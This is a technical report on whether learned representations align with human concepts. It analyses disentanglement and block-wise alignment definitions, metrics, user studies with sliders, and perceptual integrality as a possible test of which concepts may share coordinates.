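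A coordinate equal to twice an object's size plus a little noise satisfies both conditions. Allowing noise makes the definition more realistic, because learned rules are never exact. An earlier version, from 2022, had no noise term. D1 allows several coordinates to represent the same factor, since a person can trace every copy back to it. It forbids mixing a factor with anything else, including factors the person does not understand, because a coordinate that combined colour with a nameless camera property would be as hard to name as one that combined colour with shape.

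The same definition applies when the person's concepts differ from the factors. H then replaces the factors, and the knobs control the person's own concepts.

By Proposition 1, D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, which is defined here using EMPIDA, Suter and colleagues' measure of how far unwanted factors can move a code. A representation is disentangled if, for every coordinate, there is a factor that reduces the coordinate's EMPIDA to zero when held fixed. If D1 holds, each coordinate depends only on its own factor and on noise, so holding that factor fixed leaves nothing for the others to change. For the reverse direction, suppose that a coordinate depends on both x and y. If either is held fixed, forcing the other to a new value still changes the coordinate. Neither factor gives an EMPIDA of zero, so the representation isn't disentangled.

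This argument requires a slightly stricter version of EMPIDA than the original, which compares only averages. Consider a coordinate that equals size plus noise, where the noise averages zero but is stronger in bright pictures. Changing the brightness does not change the coordinate's average, so the original EMPIDA is zero. But someone who sees the coordinate vary widely can tell that the picture is bright. Marconato and colleagues therefore use a version of EMPIDA that compares whole distributions, which detects the change in noise.

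The equivalence covers only the ban on mixing. A code that omits a factor can still be disentangled, but it fails D1 if the person understands that factor and expects to find it.

### A disentangled scale that nobody can read

D2 makes alignment a stronger condition than disentanglement. Suppose an object comes in four sizes and one coordinate represents only size. The table gives four possible rules for that coordinate.

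| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Squared scale | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Scrambled scale | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Folded scale | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All four scales satisfy D1, because the coordinate responds only to size. The plain and squared scales also satisfy D2. On the scrambled scale, someone increasing the size step by step sees 2, 4, 1 and 3. They can tell that the coordinate is related to size, but they can't predict the third value from the first two, and a higher number doesn't mean a larger object. They could memorise four values, but Marconato and colleagues point out that a continuous factor could be shuffled just as thoroughly, leaving no list to memorise. The folded scale is worse, because it gives the smallest and largest objects the same number.

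A monotonic rule is a cautious choice. It covers every reordering and rescaling of the factors, along with many curved rules, and the authors say that some applications may need something stricter. But it excludes some codes that people read easily. If an object can be a square, an oval or a heart, its shape has no natural order, and a network may represent it with a one-hot code, in which three coordinates are set to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). However one orders the shapes, the coordinate for the middle one goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, which violates D2. The sine and cosine of an angle also violate it, because each rises and falls over a full turn. In both codes, every coordinate depends on only one factor, so D1 holds, but a person has to read several coordinates together.

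### Block-wise alignment

Definition 8 replaces single factors and single coordinates with groups. It divides the coordinates that the person reads into blocks that do not overlap, and does the same with the factors that the person understands. A map Π then assigns a block of factors to each block of coordinates. A representation is block-wise aligned if some such division exists for which every block of coordinates J′ has the form

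M_J′ = μ_J′(G_Π(J′), N_J′)

and meets two conditions, which the authors again call D1 and D2:

- **D1, block-wise disentanglement.** Each block of coordinates depends on one block of factors and on noise, and on nothing else.
- **D2.** Each rule μ_J′ is simulatable, meaning that the person can predict what it will do. It is also invertible on average. After averaging over the noise, each setting of the factors gives a different code, so the code determines the setting. For continuous factors, both the rule and its inverse must be smooth.

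Name transfer now works one block at a time. The person turns the knobs for x and y, sees the first two coordinates change, and calls the pair "position". Turning the colour knob does not change this pair (D1), and the person can anticipate how the pair will change (D2). A footnote in the preprint adds that blocks could in principle overlap. For example, a position in three dimensions could be split into the pairs xy, yz and xz.

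Marconato and colleagues distinguish two situations that the definition covers. In the first, the concepts already belong to a common block, and the network transforms them together. In the second, the concepts can change independently but are "semantically compatible", and the network mixes them anyway. They add that disentanglement research often neglects the second situation. The rotated and polar codes are examples of it, since an object can move horizontally without moving vertically.

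Their examples of acceptable mixing include one-hot codes, polar coordinates for a position, and rotating and shifting the coordinate axes before rescaling each coordinate. They relate this to weak identifiability, a property of learning methods that recover the factors g only up to a transformation Ag + b, where A is a matrix and b a constant shift. The restriction to blocks matters because the hue-mixed code as a whole also has the form Ag + b, so weak identifiability of the whole code would not separate colour from position.

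The authors mention a conformal map of an object's position as an example of mixing that may not be interpretable. Such a map preserves the angles at which lines cross but can bend the lines and change distances. One conformal map replaces (x, y) with (x² − y², 2xy), and it is invertible as long as x stays positive. It sends the position (3, 4) to (−7, 24). Moving the object one unit to the right from (3, 4) adds 7 to the first number and 8 to the second, but the same move from (1, 1) adds 3 and 2. The authors say that such a map "may not be simple at all to simulate".

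A likely reason the squaring map is harder to follow than the polar code is that people already have the concepts "distance" and "direction", but hardly anyone has a concept for x² − y². If so, whether a map is simulatable depends on the reader's vocabulary as well as on the formula. Preserving angles can't explain the difficulty, because rotations and shifts also preserve angles, and so does the polar code if one takes the logarithm of the distance and measures the angle in radians. In both the polar code and the squaring map, the effect of a step to the right depends on where the object starts, so that doesn't explain the difference either.

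Invertibility tightly constrains how a single coordinate can encode a single continuous factor, because a smooth invertible rule on a line has to be monotonic. Once two factors share a block, it allows almost anything. For example, a code could rotate each position about the centre of the picture by 90 degrees times the square of its distance from the centre. This sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), (2, 0) to (2, 0) and (3, 0) to (0, 3), so the code swings round the centre faster and faster as the object moves steadily to the right. The rule is smooth, one can reverse it by rotating each point back, and colour does not affect it, so only the requirement that it be "simulatable" can exclude it. That requirement is also the only part of this definition that can exclude the scrambled scale for four sizes, which is invertible and which D2 of Definition 6 excluded by a mathematical test.

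### The four codes under the definition

The codes from the start of the report show how much depends on the choice of blocks. The table assumes that the person understands x, y and hue. For the polar case, it also assumes that the object stays away from the origin and from the line where the angle jumps.

| Code | Definition 6 | Definition 8 with blocks {x, y} and {hue} | Definition 8 with blocks {x, hue} and {y} |
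|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Rotated | Fails D1 | Aligned | Fails D1 |
| Polar | Fails D1 | Aligned | Fails D1 |
| Hue-mixed | Fails D1 | Fails D1 | Depends on whether it is simulatable |

With position as a block, the definition classifies the codes as most people would want. The rotated and polar codes satisfy it. We can rule out the hue-mixed code without appealing to human psychology, because its first coordinate depends on both blocks.

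But Definition 8 requires only that some suitable division exists, so we can group x with hue in the hue-mixed code. This grouping satisfies D1, and the code is invertible, so the only remaining requirement is that a person can simulate the mixing. The arithmetic is no harder than in the rotated code. If we measure hue in tenths and call it u, the first two hue-mixed coordinates are x + u and x − u. The first two rotated coordinates are (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. Apart from a factor of √2 and a change of sign, these are the same formulas with u in place of y. The authors accept this kind of mixing, which rotates the axes and rescales the coordinates.

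So if "simulatable" means only that a person can calculate the result, anyone who can follow the rotated code can follow the hue-mixed one. Rejecting only the hue-mixed code requires assuming that people find the same sum harder when it combines horizontal position with colour than when it combines two directions. They may well find it harder, because an object's two coordinates give a place in the picture and a person can imagine tilted axes, but there is nothing obvious to imagine for "three steps right plus two tenths of hue". The mathematics of the definition does not establish this assumption about people.

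### Compatible according to whom?

Marconato and colleagues never define semantic compatibility. They introduce it as a consequence of D2, which "intuitively" restricts each block to compatible concepts. They argue that if nose shape and sky colour shared a block, changing one might alter the representation of the other, and a user would be unable to simulate the rule without working out how the network had mixed them. Compatibility therefore depends on simulatability, which they say depends "crucially" on a person's knowledge and cognitive limits. They acknowledge that how well a reader understands a representation is hard to define, and that this makes it difficult to reach a definition that everyone would accept.

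In the September 2023 preprint, Marconato and colleagues called semantic compatibility "fundamentally a psychological issue" and said that researchers could assess simulatability through user studies. One of the journal's referees asked for a reference to support the claim about psychology. Marconato and colleagues replied that they had reworded the text to avoid the claim, since it was "not central to our message". Neither the sentence about psychology nor the one about user studies appears in the version published that November.

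Deleting these sentences does not alter the definition, since D2 still requires rules that someone can simulate. The remark that compatible concepts can be blended without harm moved from a footnote into the main text, which gives compatibility more prominence. But the deleted sentences named one kind of evidence that could settle whether two concepts are compatible, and the published version names none.

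Another referee doubted that the framework gives an operational definition of interpretability, arguing that researchers usually can't observe a person's concepts and so can't verify that a representation matches them. The referee also found the human side "relatively sidelined" in a paper that claimed to focus on it. Marconato and colleagues answered that by human concepts they mean the ones people can put into words, chiefly nouns and adjectives. People can label pictures with these if asked. Labeling is expensive, so researchers seldom do it, but Marconato and colleagues consider it necessary because otherwise a person and a machine may both use the term "red ball" with different meanings.

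Choosing whose labels to collect is also a problem. Paid online workers can label everyday objects but not medical scans, and labels from general databases or language models may miss a concept or merge several meanings of a word. The paper suggests training first on generic labels and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the person who will use it, or asking that person only about the concepts that match worst.

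This answer is reasonable for Definition 6, because a person who labels enough pictures with sizes and colours supplies what D1 and D2 need. It is weaker for Definition 8, because the labels do not show which concepts the person would group together or which rules they could follow. The referee recommended publication in the second round but still found the claim that the formulas capture elements of human subjectivity "rather strong". The referee called this a philosophical point that did not affect the work's technical merit.

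### When one concept causes another

So far, changing one coordinate has left the others unchanged, but many concepts affect one another. Heating a piece of metal makes it glow, so its temperature affects its colour. A person who knows this would not call a coordinate "temperature" if raising it left the representation of colour unchanged.

Definition 8 covers this case because it makes no assumption about causal relations between blocks. Marconato and colleagues describe a representation with three coordinates, where M₁ is the metal's temperature in degrees Celsius, M₂ is its colour, and M₃ is its temperature in Fahrenheit. Heating the metal from 600 to 900°C changes M₁ from 600 to 900 and M₃ from 1,112 to 1,652. M₂ also changes because the metal's glow changes. Painting the metal changes only M₂. If the colour is held fixed while the metal is heated, only M₁ and M₃ change.

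Proposition 4 generalises the example. In a block-wise aligned representation, once someone has set a block of factors, forcing other factors to new values has no effect on the matching block of coordinates, and different settings of the factors produce different average codes. The first claim follows from D1, because each block of coordinates depends only on its matching factors, and the second follows from invertibility. The representation therefore reproduces the effects of interventions without containing any causal links of its own. In the example, M₂ changes with the heat because the metal's colour changes, not because M₁ acts on M₂.

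The authors conclude that people can complete name transfer even when concepts affect one another, as long as not too many change at once. That conclusion also requires simulatability, which the proof of Proposition 4 doesn't use. The proposition would still hold for a code that scrambled the temperature scale, even though nobody could read such a code.

Name transfer only covers what happens when a person changes the world and watches the representation. Editing the representation goes the other way, and Example 3 in the paper shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the machine has its own causal model, a set of rules for how a change in one coordinate should affect the others. In the person's model, temperature affects colour. In the machine's model, the corresponding coordinates, M₁ and M₂, are unconnected, although each matches its concept perfectly. If the person heats the metal, both coordinates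 change. But if the person raises M₁ directly and the machine computes the consequences, M₂ stays the same, and the representation now corresponds to very hot metal with the colour of cold metal.

To rule this out, Marconato and colleagues add a requirement called an aligned causal abstraction. For every possible intervention, the effect on the coordinates must be the same whether one works out the consequences in the person's model and translates the result, or translates the intervention first and works out its consequences in the machine's model. Earlier definitions of causal abstraction also required this consistency, but not a translation that a person could follow. Block-wise alignment is therefore necessary for an aligned causal abstraction but does not guarantee it. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that invertible changes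 within blocks preserve one of the earlier kinds, constructive causal abstractions, provided one also updates the link between blocks and concepts. Their theorem does not require a translation that a person can simulate, so a change it permits can still make a block unreadable.

### How much alignment communication needs

Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment is enough for a person to understand a machine. They consider how an explanation is presented about as important as what it contains, since a reader may be inattentive, confused or overwhelmed by the amount of information. For example, an aligned code with 500 coordinates would satisfy every condition of Definition 6 but still be exhausting to read.

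Perfect alignment is not necessary either. People often communicate well without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, so small differences between a person's concept and the machine's are unlikely to do much harm. How large a difference is tolerable depends on the application. It may also be enough for only some concepts to match. If a model sorts apples into ripe and unripe, the person needs to understand only the concepts that appear in its explanations, and perhaps only some of their values. The explanations may include "red" but will never include "blue", so it does no harm if the model's version of "blue" is strange.

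These concessions make the definition more practical, and they also apply to blocks. A little colour information in the position coordinates would violate D1 but might not mislead anyone. The authors offer no threshold, though, and what counts as small depends on what the person does with the code. Someone who only wants to know roughly where an object is can ignore a slight shift due to colour, but editing the coordinates may produce a visible error.

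Alignment can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. Suppose researchers want to translate a network's representation into a person's ℓ concepts, each of which is either present or absent. If the representation and the concepts are related by an arbitrary invertible rule, the researchers may need up to 2^ℓ examples, one for each combination of concepts, which is 1,024 for ten concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that if the representation is aligned, one intervention per concept is enough to find its coordinate, so the number of examples grows only in proportion to ℓ. Blocks would lie in between. If the ten concepts were in five known blocks of two, each block would have four combinations, so 20 examples would be enough even if the researchers tested the blocks one at a time. If all ten were in one block, the researchers could still need up to 1,024.

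### Measuring alignment

The paper discusses two ways to measure alignment for Definition 6. The first is linear DCI, Eastwood and Williams's score with linear predictors. Researchers rescale the factors and coordinates to between 0 and 1 and add a penalty that favours predictions from few coordinates. If the predictions are accurate and each coordinate helps to predict at most one factor, the coordinates do not mix factors and each is linearly related to its factor, so both D1 and D2 hold.

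The reverse is not true, because a monotonic rule need not be a straight line. If size varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the coordinate equals its square, the best linear rule explains about 94% of the variation in size. The code is perfectly aligned, but linear DCI scores it as slightly inaccurate. More strongly curved rules would score worse.

Marconato and colleagues therefore prefer to measure D1 and D2 separately. For D1, they recommend the interventional robustness score of Suter and colleagues. For D2, they suggest taking many pairs of values for one factor while holding the others fixed, and recording the distance between the two values and the distance between the resulting average codes for each pair. Spearman's rank correlation then measures whether larger changes in the factor go with larger changes in the code. It is 1 if ranking the pairs by either distance gives the same order,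 and −1 if the two orders are opposite.

Four sizes form six pairs. On the plain scale, the correlation is 1. On the scrambled scale, it is −0.9, because the codes for neighbouring sizes are far apart and those for the smallest and largest sizes are close together. The measure therefore detects the scrambling, but it is not an exact test of D2 either, since it compares distances instead of checking the order. If the codes for the four sizes were 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, they would rise with size, but the correlation would be only 0.77.

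For the plain, rotated and hue-mixed codes, this correlation is 1 for every factor, because changing one factor by a given amount moves the code a proportional distance, wherever the object is. D2 as measured here therefore does not distinguish acceptable mixing from unacceptable mixing, and the definition has to rely on the robustness score to do so. As the sprite example showed, that score separates the rotated code from the hue-mixed one only after someone has chosen position as the unit.

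Marconato and colleagues state that no existing metric suits block-wise alignment or concepts that affect one another. They also warn that measurement would be demanding, because the number of combinations of concepts grows exponentially with the number of concepts. They know of only one concept-based model trained explicitly for alignment, their own GlanceNets of 2022, and they say it can't handle concepts that do not vary separately. In their reply to the referees, they said they planned to design practical metrics for alignment and block-wise alignment "in the near future".

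No metric published since then appears to test Definition 8 as a whole. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) proposes a score called EDI, but the ideal is still a distinct code for each factor. The metrics that Joshi and colleagues tested in 2026 either penalise all mixing or allow it across blocks.

The closest approach comes from Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*. Real factors depend on one another. A banana is usually yellow, so even a coordinate that represents only shape carries some information about colour, and many existing scores would count this as a fault. Their method divides the coordinates into separate groups, one for each factor, and tests each group for two properties. A group Z is minimal if it contains no information about the picture X beyond what the factor Y provides,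 or I(Z; X | Y) = 0, where I is mutual information. It is sufficient if the picture contains no information about the factor beyond what the group provides, or I(Y; X | Z) = 0.

If we treat position as a single factor, this comes close to a test of block-wise disentanglement. The first two rotated coordinates are minimal and sufficient for position, because they determine x and y and contain nothing else. The first two hue-mixed coordinates are neither minimal, because they contain hue, nor sufficient, because they lack y. The researcher still has to decide that position is one factor, and the method does not test whether anyone can understand the mixing. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible relabelling, so the scrambled scale is as minimal and sufficient for size as the plain one.

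## Whether people can read mixed representations

Block-wise alignment lets related concepts share coordinates if a person can follow how the coordinates combine them. Marconato and colleagues didn't provide a test for this condition, D2. The evidence for it has to come from people. A good test gives them a task that depends on understanding the code, such as predicting how a picture will change when a coordinate changes, or setting the coordinates to produce a particular picture. Asking them whether they understand the code isn't enough, because they may mistakenly think they do.

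Someone may do badly with a mixed code because the formula is difficult or because the concepts do not belong together. Comparing the rotated and hue-mixed codes could help show which, since they combine different pairs of concepts by nearly the same arithmetic. If people could use the rotated code but not the hue-mixed one, the arithmetic would not explain the difference.

### Matching a picture with sliders

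Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced a task in which people adjust a code themselves, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. A participant sees two pictures, each of which a decoder generates from a code. The participant tries to match one picture to the other by changing its code with sliders, one for each coordinate. The picture updates immediately, and the screen shows how closely the two agree. The participant has to reach 90% agreement (75% for handwritten digits) but may skip a target after trying for 30 seconds (45 for digits).

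Ross and colleagues used the dSprites, Sinelines and MNIST datasets. Sinelines consists of graphs that add a wave to a straight line, and its five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, which has labels for the digits but no known factors for the handwriting.

For dSprites and Sinelines, the team compared three models with five coordinates each. The true-factor model draws pictures directly from the five factors, so each coordinate carries one factor. The ordinary autoencoder learns to compress and redraw pictures without the VAE's penalty, and its coordinates mixed the factors heavily. The VAE mixed them less. For the digits, the team added InfoGAN, which is trained to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real, and β-TCVAE, which penalises statistical dependence between coordinates.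 They also trained a β-TCVAE with digit labels and an extra coordinate for the digit.

Ninety online workers worked on dSprites or Sinelines, but only 30 of them did the reconstruction task, each with all three models. Another 105 worked on digits, with 15 for each version of a model. Thirteen students also did the tasks while thinking aloud. The table gives the online workers' average results, with the DCI disentanglement score where the factors are known.

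| Data | Model | DCI | Targets reached | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | VAE | – | 40% | 5.9 |
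| Digits | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE with labels | – | 73% | 3.4 |

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.00011. On both dSprites and Sinelines, the autoencoder and the true-factor model differed significantly in targets reached. The VAE's position in the middle is less certain. On the digits, the autoencoder and the β-TCVAE with labels did not differ significantly in targets reached (p = 0.0006), but they did in the total error that participants accumulated while they worked.

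The remaining 60 workers did a simpler task, in which they judged whether one hidden coordinate of a picture was low, medium or high, using other pictures as a guide. This task did not rank the models reliably. In one version with Sinelines, people answered correctly 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. The students' comments suggest this was because they matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. Some questions about the true factors were also nearly impossible, because a rotation close to zero looks the same as one close to a full turn, although one is "low" and the other "high".

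Reconstruction seems to depend more on understanding. Students who understood the sliders could go through them once, knowing which way to move each. Those who didn't often moved one slider at a time and watched the agreement score. One student said this took so little thought that they could "hold a conversation" meanwhile. In the digit models, only about 20% of the students could name any of the autoencoder's sliders, but all could name at least one in the β-TCVAE with labels. Several also chose similar names for the same slider, such as "rotate" and "Rotation".

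The ranking could also reflect the range of pictures each model can draw. The autoencoder reproduced the digits most accurately, so it can draw a wider range, and someone moving the sliders at random would take longer to find the target. Ross and colleagues answer that the true-factor model for Sinelines can draw every graph exactly and still gave the best results. They also excluded people who reached none of the seven digit targets, which left 42% of the participants for a ten-coordinate autoencoder and 88% for the matching β-TCVAE with labels. The exclusions probably made the hardest models look easier than they were, so they can't account for the ranking.

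### A student and two diagonal sliders

The study's true-factor models do not mix factors at all, while its autoencoders mix nearly everything. The results show that people struggle with thorough mixing. The study was not designed to separate within-block from cross-block mixing, so it does not show whether x mixed with y is easier to use than x mixed with size.

Both VAEs had a DCI score of 0.40, but people found the dSprites one much harder, at 6.2 compared with 4.1 for Sinelines. The true-factor models were about equally hard, so the datasets alone do not explain the gap. Ross and colleagues suggest that the kind of mixing may explain it. The Sinelines VAE separated slope, height and the wave from one another. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders moved the object diagonally, much as the coordinates of the rotated code would.

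A graduate student who tried the dSprites VAE worked out that one slider changed the object's size and two others moved it, so name transfer succeeded for the block. But the student found the diagonal movement confusing and had to experiment with the sliders to place the object correctly. A person may therefore know what a block represents without being able to control it, which counts against the assumption that mixing x with y is harmless. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one person and the paths were curved as well as tilted.

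The sliders may also be part of the problem. In the rotated code, moving an object straight to the right means raising one slider by 0.71 and lowering another by the same amount. A person who could drag a point around a square, setting both coordinates at once, would hardly notice the tilt. Ross and colleagues cite psychologist John Sweller's theory that interacting elements are harder to understand when explained separately. They suggest grouping the sliders when a model has many coordinates.

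*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an interface that shows grids of pictures, with each grid varying along two directions of the representation. The paper reports that the grids gave people more control and a better understanding than an interface with one slider per direction. But the grids used directions fitted to a small neighbourhood of the representation, while the sliders used directions fitted to the whole of it, so the comparison doesn't show how much pairing directions helped.

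A study could isolate the effect of meaning by giving people the rotated and hue-mixed codes. With either code, moving the object one step to the right requires moving two sliders: one up and one down in the rotated code, and both up in the hue-mixed code. The researchers would need to scale hue so that equal slider movements produced equally noticeable changes. They could also ask people to predict each change before seeing it, so that they couldn't succeed by trial and error. Repeating the study with a square control in place of each pair of sliders would show how much the interface matters.

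### What newer user studies measure

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied six vision networks using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a representation as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with maps of where it responded. They then either clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to respond, or described what it represented. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

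Colin and colleagues scored the clicks on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The networks' scores ranged from 71 to 86, so people could often tell where a feature would respond. But people were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, the network that scored lowest both on clicks and on how well different people's descriptions agreed.

The team also checked an older test, in which people see example pictures for a neuron and choose which of two new pictures activates it. They replaced the most informative examples with pictures that revealed almost nothing about the neuron. People should then have chosen correctly half the time, but they did so 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, probably because they could still rule out the wrong picture. Measured against these baselines, the ranking of the two networks reversed. A study of mixed codes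 would need a similar baseline, such as how often people reach a target by moving the sliders at random.

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, come closer to testing blocks. Their image classifier, LCBM, learns concepts without labels and gives each one a group of coordinates and a score for whether it is present. The coordinates can hold details such as a vehicle's colour and size. The researchers compared LCBM with BotCL, which represents each concept by a single number. Seventy-two people each answered 18 questions. They saw pictures that illustrated a concept and had to find one that didn't belong, choose another that did, or name the concept.

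People did better with LCBM, by up to 25% at finding the intruder and up to 64% at choosing the extra picture. They also agreed more on names. This suggests that a concept can occupy a group of coordinates and still be easy to recognise. But people saw only pictures, so the study does not show whether they could read a vehicle's colour or size from the group of coordinates. The two methods also differ in other ways.

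*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) describes three studies, with 23, 22 and 21 participants, in which people compared explanations, picked relevant concepts and rated descriptions of pictures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares people's judgements of explanations with computed scores, including one for whether a neuron's example pictures have several distinct meanings. Such a score might flag a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, but it would not show whether people could understand a neuron that mixes related ones.

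None of these studies compares a block of related concepts with an equally complicated block of unrelated ones.

### Dimensions that people perceive together

Psychologists have studied a similar question about perception. *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* (2026) traces the distinction between integral and separable dimensions to the psychologist Wendell Garner. People perceive integral dimensions, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour, as a whole and can't easily attend to one alone. They can judge separable dimensions, such as size and colour, independently.

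Garner's best-known test measures how quickly people sort things. Suppose we want to know whether brightness and saturation are integral. We make four colour patches that combine two levels of brightness with two of saturation, and ask a person to sort them by brightness as fast as possible. The person does this under three conditions:

1. Saturation stays the same throughout. This gives a baseline for speed and accuracy.
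2. Saturation varies at random, and the person has to ignore it. If sorting becomes slower or less accurate, the dimensions interfere with each other.
3. Saturation varies together with brightness, so that the brighter patches are always the more saturated ones. If sorting becomes faster, the person is using both dimensions at once.

Integral dimensions typically show both effects, and separable ones show little of either. The experimenter then repeats the test with people sorting by saturation, because interference can be stronger in one direction than the other.

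*Testing separability and independence of perceptual dimensions with general recognition theory* (2016), a guide to software for analysing such tests, includes an example with no clear interference. Accuracy fell from 88% to 83% when the irrelevant dimension varied, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13), and people did not become slower. According to the guide, interference can have two causes, which the sorting test can't distinguish. The irrelevant dimension may change how the relevant one looks or how the person decides between the answers.

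In another test, people group things freely. For example, they might be given three squares. Square A has size 1 and brightness 1, square B has size 1 and brightness 4, and square C has size 2 and brightness 2. A and B are the same size, but A and C are more similar overall. People will tend to group A with B if they perceive size and brightness separately, and A with C if they perceive the two as a whole.

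The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors used this distinction in his theory of conceptual spaces, which represents concepts as regions in a space of qualities. He defined a domain as a set of dimensions that are integral with one another and separable from all other dimensions. Hue, saturation and brightness form the domain of colour. Size is not part of it, because people can judge size without being affected by colour.

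### Could sorting speed identify compatible concepts?

A domain looks very much like a block of semantically compatible concepts. If x and y interfered with each other in Garner's test, but neither interfered with hue, we would have a reason to treat position as a block and keep hue out of it. That result would give us a distinction between x + y and x + hue based on human perception, which the formulas lack. *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* gives a symbol's position and colour as an example of separable dimensions.

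The link is an inference, however. Garner did not design his test for learned representations, and Marconato and colleagues do not offer a test of compatibility. There are also several reasons to doubt that integrality and compatibility are the same.

Garner's test measures whether people perceive two concepts together, regardless of how a code mixes them. If people do perceive x and y together, the rotated code would pass, but so would the code in the previous section that swings an object round the centre faster and faster as it moves outwards, because both mix only x and y. A task like reconstruction would have to test whether a person can follow the mixing.

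People can also learn to read mixtures of concepts that they perceive separately. Body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Someone who weighs 70 kg and is 1.75 m tall has an index of 22.9. A doctor can easily tell weight from height, but can also read the combined number easily because it has a name and a familiar use. If Garner's test found weight and height separable, that wouldn't rule out letting them share a block.

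Many concepts, such as a patient's prognosis or the tone of a contract, aren't perceptual, and it is hard to see how an experimenter could flash them on a screen for half a second. Psychologists also usually test dimensions in pairs, whereas a block may contain many. *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* cautions that dimensions that seem separable in pairs may affect one another when more are present. It also describes integral and separable as the ends of a continuum, so someone would still have to choose a cut-off.

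Garner's test is therefore most useful for studying simple visual properties. Researchers could use it to propose blocks for an image dataset like dSprites before training a network, then run a reconstruction study to check whether people find those blocks easier to use.

### Four symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that a useful definition of interpretability should tell researchers what to test and how to build a model that passes. Their definition consists of four symmetries, or transformations that preserve structure, which they hypothesise are together enough.

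Inference equivariance says that a person can predict the model's answers. Let m be the model, h the person's own mental model of it, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the person's. Then, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Barbiero and colleagues require that running the model and translating its answer give the same result as translating the input and letting the person work out the answer. They credit Marconato and colleagues as the inspiration for this condition. They consider it essential but not sufficient, partly because someone could predict a model's answers without understanding how it reaches them.

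A person can't compare answers for every possible picture. Information invariance makes the check manageable because the model should first reduce the picture X to a much smaller summary Z that keeps everything relevant to the answer Y. For a cat picture, the summary might include the shape of the ears but not the brightness of one pixel. The requirement to keep everything relevant is the sufficiency condition from Almudévar and Ortega's method, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, applied to the answer instead of a factor.

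Concept-closure invariance requires the model's terms to mean the same as the person's. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, where the objects are all those that fit every description and the descriptions are all those that fit every object. Translating "black" as "noir" preserves the concept because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" (one) does not.

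Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the person can reason about. For example, a model might answer yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. A student who can only think in weighted sums, where each condition adds a fixed amount to a score, cannot interpret this model. No such score matches it, because if each condition alone raises the score, both together raise it further, but the model's answer goes back to no. A researcher who can also subtract a term that switches on only when both conditions hold can interpret the model. With conditions x₁ and x₂ equal to 0 or 1, the score x₁ + x₂ − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise.

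### Testing the polar and hue-mixed codes

Barbiero and colleagues give definitions precise enough to apply to the polar and hue-mixed codes, though they do not discuss codes like these. Suppose a network has to classify whether an object is to the right of x = 3.5. It can recover x from the polar code as the distance times the cosine of the angle, and from the hue-mixed code as half the sum of the first two coordinates.

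Information invariance doesn't favour either code here. Both are far smaller than the picture and contain everything needed for the answer. Each also includes something irrelevant, since the polar code's distance and angle reveal y, and the first two hue-mixed coordinates reveal hue. A different task could favour one of them. If the answer depended on the whole position, the polar code could leave out its hue coordinate, while the hue-mixed code would need all three. If it depended on x and hue, the first two hue-mixed coordinates would be enough, but the polar code would need all of its coordinates.

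Concept-closure invariance depends on the descriptions available to the person. If they can only describe objects by x, y and hue, a distance of 5 matches no description, because it covers objects at (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0). A value of 5 on the first hue-mixed coordinate also matches none, because it covers both an object with x = 3 and hue 0.2 and one with x = 4 and hue 0.1. Both codes satisfy the invariance if we translate these coordinates in pairs, because the polar pair determines x and y, and the hue-mixed pair determines x and hue.

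If the familiar description "five units from the corner" were added to the list, the polar distance would be a concept by itself, whereas no familiar description fits the first hue-mixed coordinate. But the definition takes the list of descriptions as given, so someone could also add "x plus ten times the hue is 5".

Structural invariance does distinguish the codes, though not always in the way one would expect. The student who thinks in weighted sums can handle the hue-mixed code, because the rule is that the first two coordinates add up to more than 7. The same student can't handle the polar code, because no weighted sum of distance and angle matches the boundary x = 3.5, which lies at a distance of 3.5 at 0°, 4.04 at 30° and 7 at 60°. Someone used to reading maps might manage the polar code but struggle with the hue-mixed one.

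| What the person can reason with | Polar code | Hue-mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of any coordinates | Fails | Passes |
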